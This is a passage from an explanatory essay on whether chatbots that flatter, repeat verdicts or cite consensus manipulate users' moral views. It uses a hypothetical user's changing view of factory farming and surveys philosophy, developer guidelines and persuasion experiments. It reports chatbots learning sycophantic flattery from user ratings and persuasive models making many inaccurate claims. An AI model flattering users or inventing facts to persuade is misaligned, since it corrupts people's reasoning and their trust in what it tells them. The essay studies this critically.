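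Manipulation may still be justified. The encyclopedia entry describes Tonya, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away probably does the right thing overall, though it would have been better to keep her away without manipulation. Similarly, it is better to use flattery to stop a man from beating his dog than to let him continue.

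### When nobody meant to influence anyone

Noggle and Renzo both describe someone trying to influence another person. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the 2025 ChatGPT update to persuade users of anything, so neither account clearly applies to it.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) assesses AI systems by their incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system can have an incentive to change people even if no human wants it to. For example, a video recommender may do better if its users become more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep watching. The incentive depends on the system's influence. If it can change people easily, doing so will often improve its score. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings has this kind of incentive to flatter its users.

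A system can have an incentive to influence someone without intending to. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if it can be "understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how that behaviour affects some objective. A chatbot that praises Anna only because training made praise more likely may do no such reasoning or planning, in which case its influence would be incidental under this definition.

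The philosopher Michael Klenk sets a lower bar for manipulation. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he accepts that the view of manipulation as trickery handles many standard cases, but argues that it fails in the cases that matter most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his own account as one on which manipulators are negligent, because they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests that foreseeable harm could replace intention, as it does in the law of negligence. Its example is a platform designed in a way that keeps people scrolling when they would rather stop. In one evening, a user may lose only the chance to do her laundry, but over time she could lose years of her life to scrolling.

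Negligence seems the right standard for sycophancy. A developer who had no way of knowing that user ratings reward flattery has not manipulated Anna, but one who knows and does nothing comes much closer to manipulating her. But if several companies' models describe farming in the same way because they learned from the same text, Anna's view could shift even though everyone took reasonable care. Nobody would have wronged her, but her belief could still be poorly supported.

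### Could a social cue be a reason?

Some philosophers doubt that cues of this kind bypass reason. Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, argues that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a mental mechanism built to respond to reasons of that kind. Levy notes that opponents and supporters of nudging usually both assume that nudges bypass reason. Opponents conclude that nudges threaten people's autonomy, and supporters reply that such influences are unavoidable.

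This argument applies to social cues because they can carry implicit testimony. A hotel sign saying that most guests reuse their towels suggests that other people considered the matter and saw no problem. A compliment might even count as testimony that Anna judges well, and a repeated verdict as evidence that the speaker stands by it.

But a mechanism that usually responds to reasons can also respond to fake ones. A social cue is a reason only if it depends in some way on what other people have noticed or worked out. A chatbot that would praise Anna whichever side she took has given no testimony about her judgement. Levy's argument therefore gives more support to value change through honest reports of what informed people think than to change through flattery or the repetition of a scripted verdict.

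Another worry applies even when the cue is accurate. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer describes the concern that nudging someone undermines her ability to reason well, which is part of guiding her own life. If Anna gets into the habit of following a chatbot's cues, she may become less able to notice when one is misleading.

### A true belief with a bad history

How Anna came to her view doesn't settle whether factory farming is wrong. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

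The origin of a belief can nevertheless affect how much confidence it deserves. Suppose a thermometer painted on a shop wall always shows 20 degrees, which is correct on some days. A customer who learns that it is only a picture should stop relying on it, but she shouldn't conclude that the temperature is something other than 20 degrees. Similarly, if repetition alone raised Anna's confidence from 50% to 70%, learning this should return it to 50%, but gives her no reason to lower it to 30%.

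A belief that rests on repetition is also less likely to change when the facts change. Suppose farmers got rid of crates and let their pigs live outdoors. Someone who had objected because of the crates would have a reason to reconsider. If Anna had objected only because she kept hearing that the farms were wrong, she might go on condemning them, or stop as soon as she began hearing a different view.

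### The old view has a history too

Anna could reply that she didn't reach her earlier view any more rationally. She grew up with Sunday roasts, her parents and friends ate meat, and supermarket advertisements showed contented pigs. If repetition and conformity count against her new view, they also count against the old one.

Philosophers have the same problem with their own beliefs. G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, noticed that philosophers trained there in his day tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. He had good arguments for accepting it, but suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. This troubled him, but he couldn't tell from it which group was right.

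The comparison means that Anna can't treat her old view as the safe default. It doesn't support her new view, however, because finding that the old one is also badly grounded gives her no reason to believe the new one. If she has no other grounds for either view, she should be unsure. In practice, people's older beliefs have often been tested more, because they have met objections from many directions. That may be true of Anna's belief that stealing is wrong, but it is less likely to be true of a belief about pigs that nobody around her ever questioned.

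The argument doesn't excuse the influencer either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train where passengers can't help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out the door just before it closes. Just as the unavoidable bumping doesn't justify what Jones did, the non-rational influence in everyone's upbringing doesn't justify adding more on purpose.

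Influence through chatbots is also more centralized than influence through parents. Parents raise their children in many different ways, so people reach adulthood disagreeing and can correct one another. A company that adjusted a popular chatbot could push much of a population in the same direction at once, leaving fewer people to object.

### How attitudes to gay people changed

Some moral changes that many people now admire seem to have spread partly through familiarity and shifting norms. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. The arguments for equal treatment existed throughout that period, so it makes sense to look for other causes as well.

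In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked people who had come to support same-sex marriage why they changed their minds. About a third mentioned knowing someone who was gay. Nearly a fifth said that the world had changed or that the change was inevitable, which sounds like a response to a trend. A similar share said that people should be free to live as they choose. People often misjudge what changed their minds, so these answers are only a rough guide.

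Research on contact between groups supports the first explanation. In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies and found that people who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The link was particularly strong for contact with gay men and lesbians. Many of the studies only measured a correlation, though, and gay people are more likely to come out to friends who already seem sympathetic. In a later analysis of many kinds of groups, Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact reduced prejudice more by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy than by adding to people's knowledge.

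Contact can still be a rational route to moral change. A man who becomes close to a gay colleague may see how much she loves her partner and how it hurts them that they can't marry. His empathy is a response to facts that bear on whether the law is fair, much as a viewer's horror at a film of a factory farm is a response to how the animals are treated. Lower anxiety is harder to classify, because it may come from mere familiarity but could also remove an obstacle to taking her situation seriously.

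Norms may have played a smaller part in changing private opinion. After the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, Tankard and Paluck found that perceived norms had changed but people's own attitudes had not. Norms could still have helped indirectly by making it safer for gay people to come out, giving more people the chance to know them.

Even if familiarity alone had led millions of people to support same-sex marriage, the case for it would rest on the reasons people can now give, and they can check those reasons no matter how they first came to agree.

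### Would she endorse the change on reflection?

A popular proposal is that a change of view is acceptable if the person endorses it on reflection. The philosopher John Christman developed a version that considers how a desire formed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. Anna could apply this to her view of meat by asking whether, knowing about the thirty repetitions, she is content to have changed her mind that way.

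The proposal allows for the fact that people sometimes welcome non-rational influence. For example, a man who wants to become more patient may put a reminder on his fridge and read it every morning. He chose the repetition and can take the note down.

The weakness is that the influence may also have produced the endorsement. After thirty repetitions, Anna's new view feels obviously right, so she may not regret how she came to hold it. If she asks her friends for a second opinion, they may have been reading the same chatbot's answers. If she asks a sycophantic chatbot whether her change of mind was sensible, it will probably say yes. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the chatbot that endorsed them as objective, so reflection would not necessarily have made them suspicious.

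She could ask instead whether her earlier self would have approved. But that gives her earlier self a veto, whatever she believed then, and it would have ruled out many changes people are now glad they made. A supporter of slavery in 1800 might have been appalled to learn he would become an abolitionist.

It seems better to ask for endorsement that doesn't depend on the influence being judged. A detective who doubts a witness looks for another witness rather than asking the same one again. Anna could spend a few weeks away from the chatbot, learn how it had influenced her, hear the best case for the other side, and then reconsider her view. Her upbringing would still shape her thinking, since nobody can reflect from outside every influence, but she only needs to set aside this one. If she keeps her view because she has found good reasons for it, those reasons now support it, and her approval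 adds little. Finding out whether she has done so is a separate, practical problem.

Anna might also approve of her new view while resenting how the chatbot changed her mind, just as the kidnapper's prisoner can be glad to know algebra.

### What developers tell their models

Developers have begun to publish rules about how their models may influence people. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company uses to train its chatbot, comes close to the bypassing account. It defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Claude should use only what Anthropic calls legitimate epistemic actions, such as sharing evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments. Appeals to emotion are allowed if they are accurate and relevant, so Claude could describe the sow's distress if it did so accurately.

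OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the first version's defaults, which included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Read literally, that would rule out good arguments as well as flattery. OpenAI organised an expanded 2025 version partly around the principle "Seek the truth together", which compares the model to a human assistant of high integrity. In that version, OpenAI told models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by hiding relevant facts or by stressing some viewpoints and omitting others.

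Anthropic and OpenAI both address flattery more directly than the other routes. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and "empty validation", and says people often see flattery as corrosive. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted its models to behave like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". Training may not achieve these aims. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and the company's own figures show that Claude is sometimes sycophantic in conversations about relationships.

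The rules on social proof depend on whether the claim is honest. Claude may not invent a figure about how many people have given up meat, or selectively emphasize a true one to create a false impression. An accurate poll is evidence about what people think, so Claude could presumably report it, even if Anna then gave it too much weight. Anthropic also restricts its customers' use of Claude through a usage policy that, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, takes effect on 12 November 2026 and bans fake reviews, fake news sites and bots that pose as humans. Clubic cites an Anthropic report that a French advertising company had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites.

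Anthropic's rules cover repetition only in part. Claude may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, which should rule out repeating a verdict to make it sound true. It would be harder to object to Claude giving its honest opinion each time a user asked, even if she asked thirty times.

Anthropic recognises that small influences can add up across many people. It asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people, and to avoid making their views more alike. It also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose its reply as a policy for all of them. This exercise could help with a slanted framing that reaches many people, but it covers only one message at a time, so it might not show what Anna's thirtieth answer adds to the previous 29.

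Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to reflective endorsement. If Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. Anna might well be upset to learn that a chatbot would have praised her whichever side she took. But the test applies when Claude is trying to influence someone, and a chatbot that had simply learned to be agreeable might never apply it.

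## How could anyone tell whether a moral view changed for reasons?

Suppose Anna spends a few weeks away from the chatbot and still thinks factory farming is wrong. When a friend asks why, she describes the sow in the crate. That is a good reason for her view, but it may not be what changed her mind. She could have adopted the view because the chatbot repeated it thirty times, and thought of the sow only when she had to explain herself. To find out, someone would have to know what she would believe now if the chatbot had given her a worse argument or had never repeated itself.

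### Why people's own explanations are not enough

Stage magicians depend on people not knowing why they chose something. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes a technique called forcing, in which the magician steers a spectator to one option and the spectator reports having chosen freely.

In their 1977 article *Telling more than we can know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often in the spectator's position. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their choices as a spectator would, by working out what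 would plausibly have caused them. Their explanations are right when the plausible cause is also the real one. Anna would therefore mention the sow whether or not it had changed her mind.

People can even give reasons for moral views they don't hold. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. One statement was that governments should be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back, exposing reversed statements beside their original ratings. Someone who had agreed with forbidding the surveillance now seemed to have agreed with permitting it.

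Participants then read out and explained three of their answers, two of which the researchers had reversed. They missed just over half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. They agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own position at least once. Some participants probably had no firm opinion, but about a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when people had marked the very end of the scale.

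Those participants can't have been reporting the reasons behind their original answers. They may still have been sincere, since there are reasonable arguments on both sides of a question like surveillance. The experiment shows that people can convincingly explain an answer they never gave, though it doesn't show that they never know their reasons.

Someone who can't give a reason for a moral view may still have one. In moral dumbfounding, a person sticks to a moral judgement, typically about a harmless act that breaks a taboo, after admitting that she can't defend it. Many have taken this as evidence that intuition drives moral judgement. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) proposes that reasons can explain it instead. For example, a reader might doubt a story's assurance that nobody could come to harm but struggle to put the doubt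 into words.

### Swapping strong arguments for weak ones

Researchers can give some people a good argument and others a bad one for the same conclusion, to test whether the bad one persuades just as well. Half of a group might read that sows spend weeks unable to turn around, and the other half that factory farms look ugly from the road. If both halves turned against factory farming equally, the quality of the argument would have made no difference.

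Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman used this method in 1981. They told university students about a plan to make them pass an extra exam before graduating, and supported it with either strong or weak arguments. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students who believed the exam would start soon than to those who believed it was ten years away. The second group paid more attention to whether the plan came from experts or from a school class.

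The method depends on how researchers decide which arguments are strong. They often test the arguments on other people first, and call an argument strong if it prompts mostly favourable thoughts. But an argument could do well in this test because it sounded familiar or flattered its readers, so the experiment might count a non-rational influence as a response to reasons.

### Many claims or good ones?

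The largest experiments on AI persuasion seem to suggest that chatbots change people's views mainly by giving them reasons. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models tried to persuade almost 77,000 UK adults on 707 political issues. The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction, to give facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point.

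Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on average, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When the AI was limited in how much it could say in a conversation, it was only about as persuasive as the human experts, and the humans who made more claims were also more persuasive.

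However, the number of claims can itself persuade people. In a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students with little stake in a proposal agreed with it more after reading nine arguments than after three, even if the arguments were poor. For students with a personal stake, the quality of the arguments mattered more than the number. Someone who receives 25 facts about farming from a chatbot in ten minutes may weigh each one, or may just conclude that the chatbot knows a lot.

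Hackenburg and colleagues didn't compare strong arguments with weak ones. In their closest test, they told one model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, and its persuasiveness did not change significantly. The two versions were too similar for a good test, and participants had no easy way to see which claims were false.

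Information-heavy persuasion was also less accurate, for both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would produce about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were about six claims and 16%.

A false claim can still give someone a motivating reason, as Desdemona's supposed infidelity did for Othello. If a chatbot invented a statistic about sows and Anna changed her mind because she believed it, she would be responding to what she thought was a good reason. She could change her view for a reason and still end up worse informed.

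### Removing the cue but keeping the argument

Researchers can also keep the argument and remove the cue. Two experiments on teaching students about the ethics of meat show why this is useful but hard to do cleanly.

In the first study, *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) split the students in four large philosophy courses in California into groups that studied either meat or charity. The meat groups read an article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms.

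About a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. Before the class, 52% of both groups' purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the meat groups and stayed the same in the charity groups. Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change in what students bought, while his two co-authors had expected a substantial one.

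The students were exposed to more than an argument, though. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some said so in class. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's, although all the students had received the same article. Some assistants may have been more likeable or better at explaining Rachels's argument. The researchers also couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random. They conclude that argument, emotion and social influence could all have played a part, and that their experiment can't separate the effects of each.

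The follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), removed some of these influences. All 730 students read the article, but only half watched the film. The teaching assistants had varied diets, so not every student had a vegetarian teacher. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% afterwards, and the film made no difference. Meat's share of the larger purchases fell from 51% to 42% among students who took the class and stayed constant among those who didn't. The drop may have been larger among students who watched the film.

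The film therefore wasn't necessary for the students' opinions to change. But removing it took away a possible source of reasons as well as a cue, because footage can show viewers how pigs live. Other cues remained, including a reading list from a university and classmates who might show agreement.

Removing a cue and changing nothing else can still mislead if the argument and the cue would each have been enough alone. Suppose a student read the article and heard that her favourite teacher was vegetarian, and either would have changed her mind. Without the teacher's remark, she would still have reached the same opinion, even if the remark was what actually persuaded her.

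### Varying the argument and the cue together

Researchers can learn more by varying argument strength and praise in the same experiment. For example, they could randomly assign people to four groups, all of which chat with a bot that opposes factory farming. Two groups would get the strong argument about crates, and two would get the weak one about ugly buildings. One group in each pair would also receive praise for its moral insight. The table gives invented figures for how far each group's average opinion moves towards the bot's view on a 100-point scale.

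| | With praise | Without praise | Difference made by praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Weak argument | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Difference made by argument quality | 3 | 4 | |

To find the average effect of argument quality, the researchers compare the two strong-argument groups with the two weak-argument groups:

effect of argument quality = (12 + 6) ÷ 2 − (9 + 2) ÷ 2 = 9 − 5.5 = 3.5 points

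They find the average effect of praise in the same way:

effect of praise = (12 + 9) ÷ 2 − (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 10.5 − 4 = 6.5 points

Praise mattered more than the quality of the argument here, but both had an effect. The two-point shift in the group with a weak argument and no praise has some other cause, such as answering the same question twice. A fifth group that chatted about something unrelated would help identify that cause.

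These figures describe group averages, so they don't mean that 35% of the people changed their minds for reasons and 65% because of praise. Each participant was in only one group, so nobody can tell how she would have responded in another. The split would also change with the materials. A sillier weak argument would make argument quality seem more important, and more lavish praise could do the same for praise, unless it put people off.

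The effect of a better argument may also depend on whether the bot praised people, which statisticians call an interaction. In the table, a better argument added 3 points with praise and 4 without, so there is hardly any interaction. If it had instead added 8 points without praise and none with it, that would suggest that people stopped weighing arguments once the bot had praised them.

The opposite pattern would be more encouraging. If a better argument added 2 points without praise and 10 with it, praise would seem to make people more attentive to the argument. Praise would still be a non-rational cue, but it would have led people to consider a reason they might otherwise have dismissed. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, affirmation made attitudes more extreme than challenge did, but only when the chatbot also gave facts. That is also an interaction, though it involved the presence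 of facts rather than their quality.

Detecting an interaction between argument quality and praise takes far more people than detecting the average effect of either. With 400 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in individual shifts, the margin of error is about 2 points for each average effect but about 4 points for the interaction. Halving the interaction's margin would take four times as many people, or 6,400 in total. A smaller experiment could easily miss the difference between praise that distracts people from an argument and praise that helps them listen.

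### Arguing the opposite side equally well

Another approach is to have the same chatbot argue for the opposite conclusion just as skilfully. If people move equally far either way, the direction depends on which side the chatbot was told to take. Lyu and colleagues found something like this when two versions of GPT-4o each moved people towards the moral principle it defended.

Despite that result, people may still have been responding to reasons. Philosophers have found serious arguments for both rule-based and outcome-based morality, and a reasonable person who hears only one set should probably move a little towards it. Unequal movement is also hard to interpret. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that students in southern California may be unusually ready to change their minds about meat, so a case against eating it might move them further than an equally good case for eating it.

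It may also be impossible to argue both sides equally well if one side has much better arguments. A chatbot might have to invent facts to argue for sow crates as well as it argues against them.

Giving everyone both sides in random order avoids some of these problems. People who weigh the arguments should reach roughly the same view whichever side they hear first. If those who hear the case against meat last end up more opposed to meat than those who hear it first, something other than the arguments has affected them. But the order would also make no difference to people who ignored both sides.

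### Revealing that the cue was empty

Someone who changed her mind because of a consensus or a compliment might change it back after learning that the consensus was invented or the compliment was automatic. The Radboud thesis on corrected majority figures came close to testing this for consensus. Researchers could go further by asking people to write down why they hold their view before the correction, then checking whether those who kept their view already had other reasons for it.

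Returning to the old view means something different for each cue. Someone who goes back after learning that a consensus was false may have been reasoning well all along, but someone who goes back after learning that the praise was automatic is correcting a mistake.

People may also overcorrect. If Anna learned that a chatbot had flattered her, she might get annoyed and reject everything it said, including its true description of the crate. Researchers might then conclude that flattery had caused the whole change, even though the argument had caused part of it.

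### Checking whether the change spreads

Researchers can ask about cases the chatbot never mentioned but to which the same principle applies. If Anna objects to factory farming because a sow suffers when she can't turn around, she should also have doubts about eggs from a hen that can't spread its wings. If she has only absorbed the sentence "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong", she may see no connection with eggs.

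In an experiment reported by Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel in 2015, participants considered a dilemma in which most people think it would be wrong to do what produces the best overall outcome. Afterwards, they agreed less with the principle that one should always produce the best outcome, and the change lasted for several hours. One would expect this change if participants noticed that their judgement about the case conflicted with the principle.

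A non-rational influence can also spread to new cases. Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up an AI's tendency to label faces as sad and applied it to new faces. Disgust at one farm could likewise spread to anything that reminds people of farming, including a farm where the animals live well. Researchers should therefore add cases that look similar but lack the feature that matters. Someone responding to the sow's confinement should object to the hen's cage but not to a pig in a muddy field.

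If a new moral view doesn't spread to related cases, that is weak evidence that it had a non-rational origin. Anna may not know how hens live, or she may think that they suffer less than pigs. She may also see the connection but prefer not to think about it because she likes eating eggs.

Her behaviour might not follow her opinion either. In the 2020 class experiment, students' opinions about factory-farmed meat correlated only weakly (−0.13) with what they bought. Some who thought it was wrong kept buying it, and others may have cut back without changing their minds.

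### Waiting and arguing back

The evidence doesn't support using persistence as a simple test of whether a view changed for reasons, even though a view someone has thought through might last longer than one she picked up from a compliment. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. We can't tell from that figure whether the people who kept their new view had better reasons for it than those who didn't.

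A change based on reasons can fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which economics students learned about the climate and health effects of meat. Meat's share of their campus meals fell from about 58% to about 54%, then slowly returned to its earlier level by the end of the academic year. The students may have forgotten the class or missed eating meat, but they probably hadn't found out that the climate science was wrong.

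A change in attitude that began with a trick can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered people's survey answers, much as in the park experiment. A week later, participants' attitudes were still closer to the altered answers, especially among those who had given arguments for them. Those arguments may have become the participants' reasons for their new attitudes, but the trick had led them to look for arguments on that side.

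Moral judgements also drift when nobody is trying to change them. Rehren (2020) compared people's answers to moral questions over time and found shifts that could not easily be explained as responses to reasons. A study of whether a change in moral view lasts therefore needs a comparison group that answers the same questions on the same dates.

Resistance to counterarguments is just as ambiguous. A weak objection should not move someone with good reasons, but it might also fail to move someone who has stopped listening. Stanley and others found that people who kept their political position after considering many reasons on both sides often became more confident in it, and that they rated the reasons for their own side more favourably. A fairer test would use both good and bad objections. If Anna's view rests on reasons, learning that most farms had abandoned crates should weaken it, while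 a clever insult about vegetarians should not.

### How many people do reasons move?

Reasons seem to change the views of a minority of people at a time. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had people choose between two options in moral dilemmas, then showed them reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both. People who saw only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than those who saw only supporting ones, but the effects were small. Whichever reasons they saw, people were more likely to keep their first decision than to change it, and they rated the reasons for it more favourably.

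This result conflicts with the class experiments less than it seems to. In 2020, the meat and charity groups differed by 14 percentage points, so the class probably didn't change most students' answers. The discussions also lasted 50 minutes and may have taught some students new facts about farms. A well-known objection to one side of a dilemma may add nothing for someone who already considered it before first choosing. Keeping the same decision can then be reasonable, though the biased ratings suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

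Some researchers try to measure how a lesson changes students' views. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, attribute such changes to students relying less on their intuitions. That makes it more plausible that the students responded to reasons, but it doesn't prove it, because a student who stops trusting her intuition about eating meat might start trusting her teacher instead.

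### Whole populations

These methods are much harder to apply to a whole country. When a view spreads over twenty years, researchers cannot compare the country with an identical one that missed the arguments, the television programmes or the chatbots. They can ask people why they changed their minds, but the answers have the same weakness as the stocking shoppers' explanations, and people may also have forgotten what they used to think.

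A company could release a new version of its chatbot in some towns before others. If support for banning crates then rose by five points in the first towns and by three in the rest, the two-point difference would understate the new version's effect if users in the first towns had influenced their friends elsewhere.

Conformity also makes it unclear what it means for a population to change for reasons. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 read about the crates and turn against factory farming because of what they learned. Another 200 then notice the shift in opinion and follow. If the information had been obviously bad, the first 100 would not have changed their minds, so the other 200 would have had nobody to follow. The town's shift depended on a reason, but 200 of the 300 people who changed their minds never considered it.

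An experiment that gives individuals strong or weak arguments would miss this second step. The difference could matter if farms later abandoned their crates, because the other 200 might not reconsider until they noticed that the first 100 had.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

Another option is to compare people's changes of view with those produced by a process most people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls for this. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gives its opinions on some proposals, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the proposals in small groups, questions experts and then gives its opinions again.

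Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy and how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six leading language models. Three-quarters discussed their assigned proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade anyone.

After people talked with the models, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls. There was no such relationship among the people who talked about travel, so it seems to have come from discussing the proposals. But opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, whereas they had moved closer together in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also narrowed in the polls but not after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy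 could explain the difference, though they didn't test this.

They also warn that similar shifts in opinion don't prove that people changed their minds in the same way. A model could use flattery to lead people to the same conclusion that participants in a deliberative poll had reached by discussion. The polls may also involve some conformity, since participants talk in small groups and can see when they are outnumbered.

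A mismatch can be misleading too. If a chatbot told people something important that a poll's briefing materials had left out, it might move their views in the opposite direction for a good reason. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one by one and being especially suspicious of any that benefit the company that made the model.
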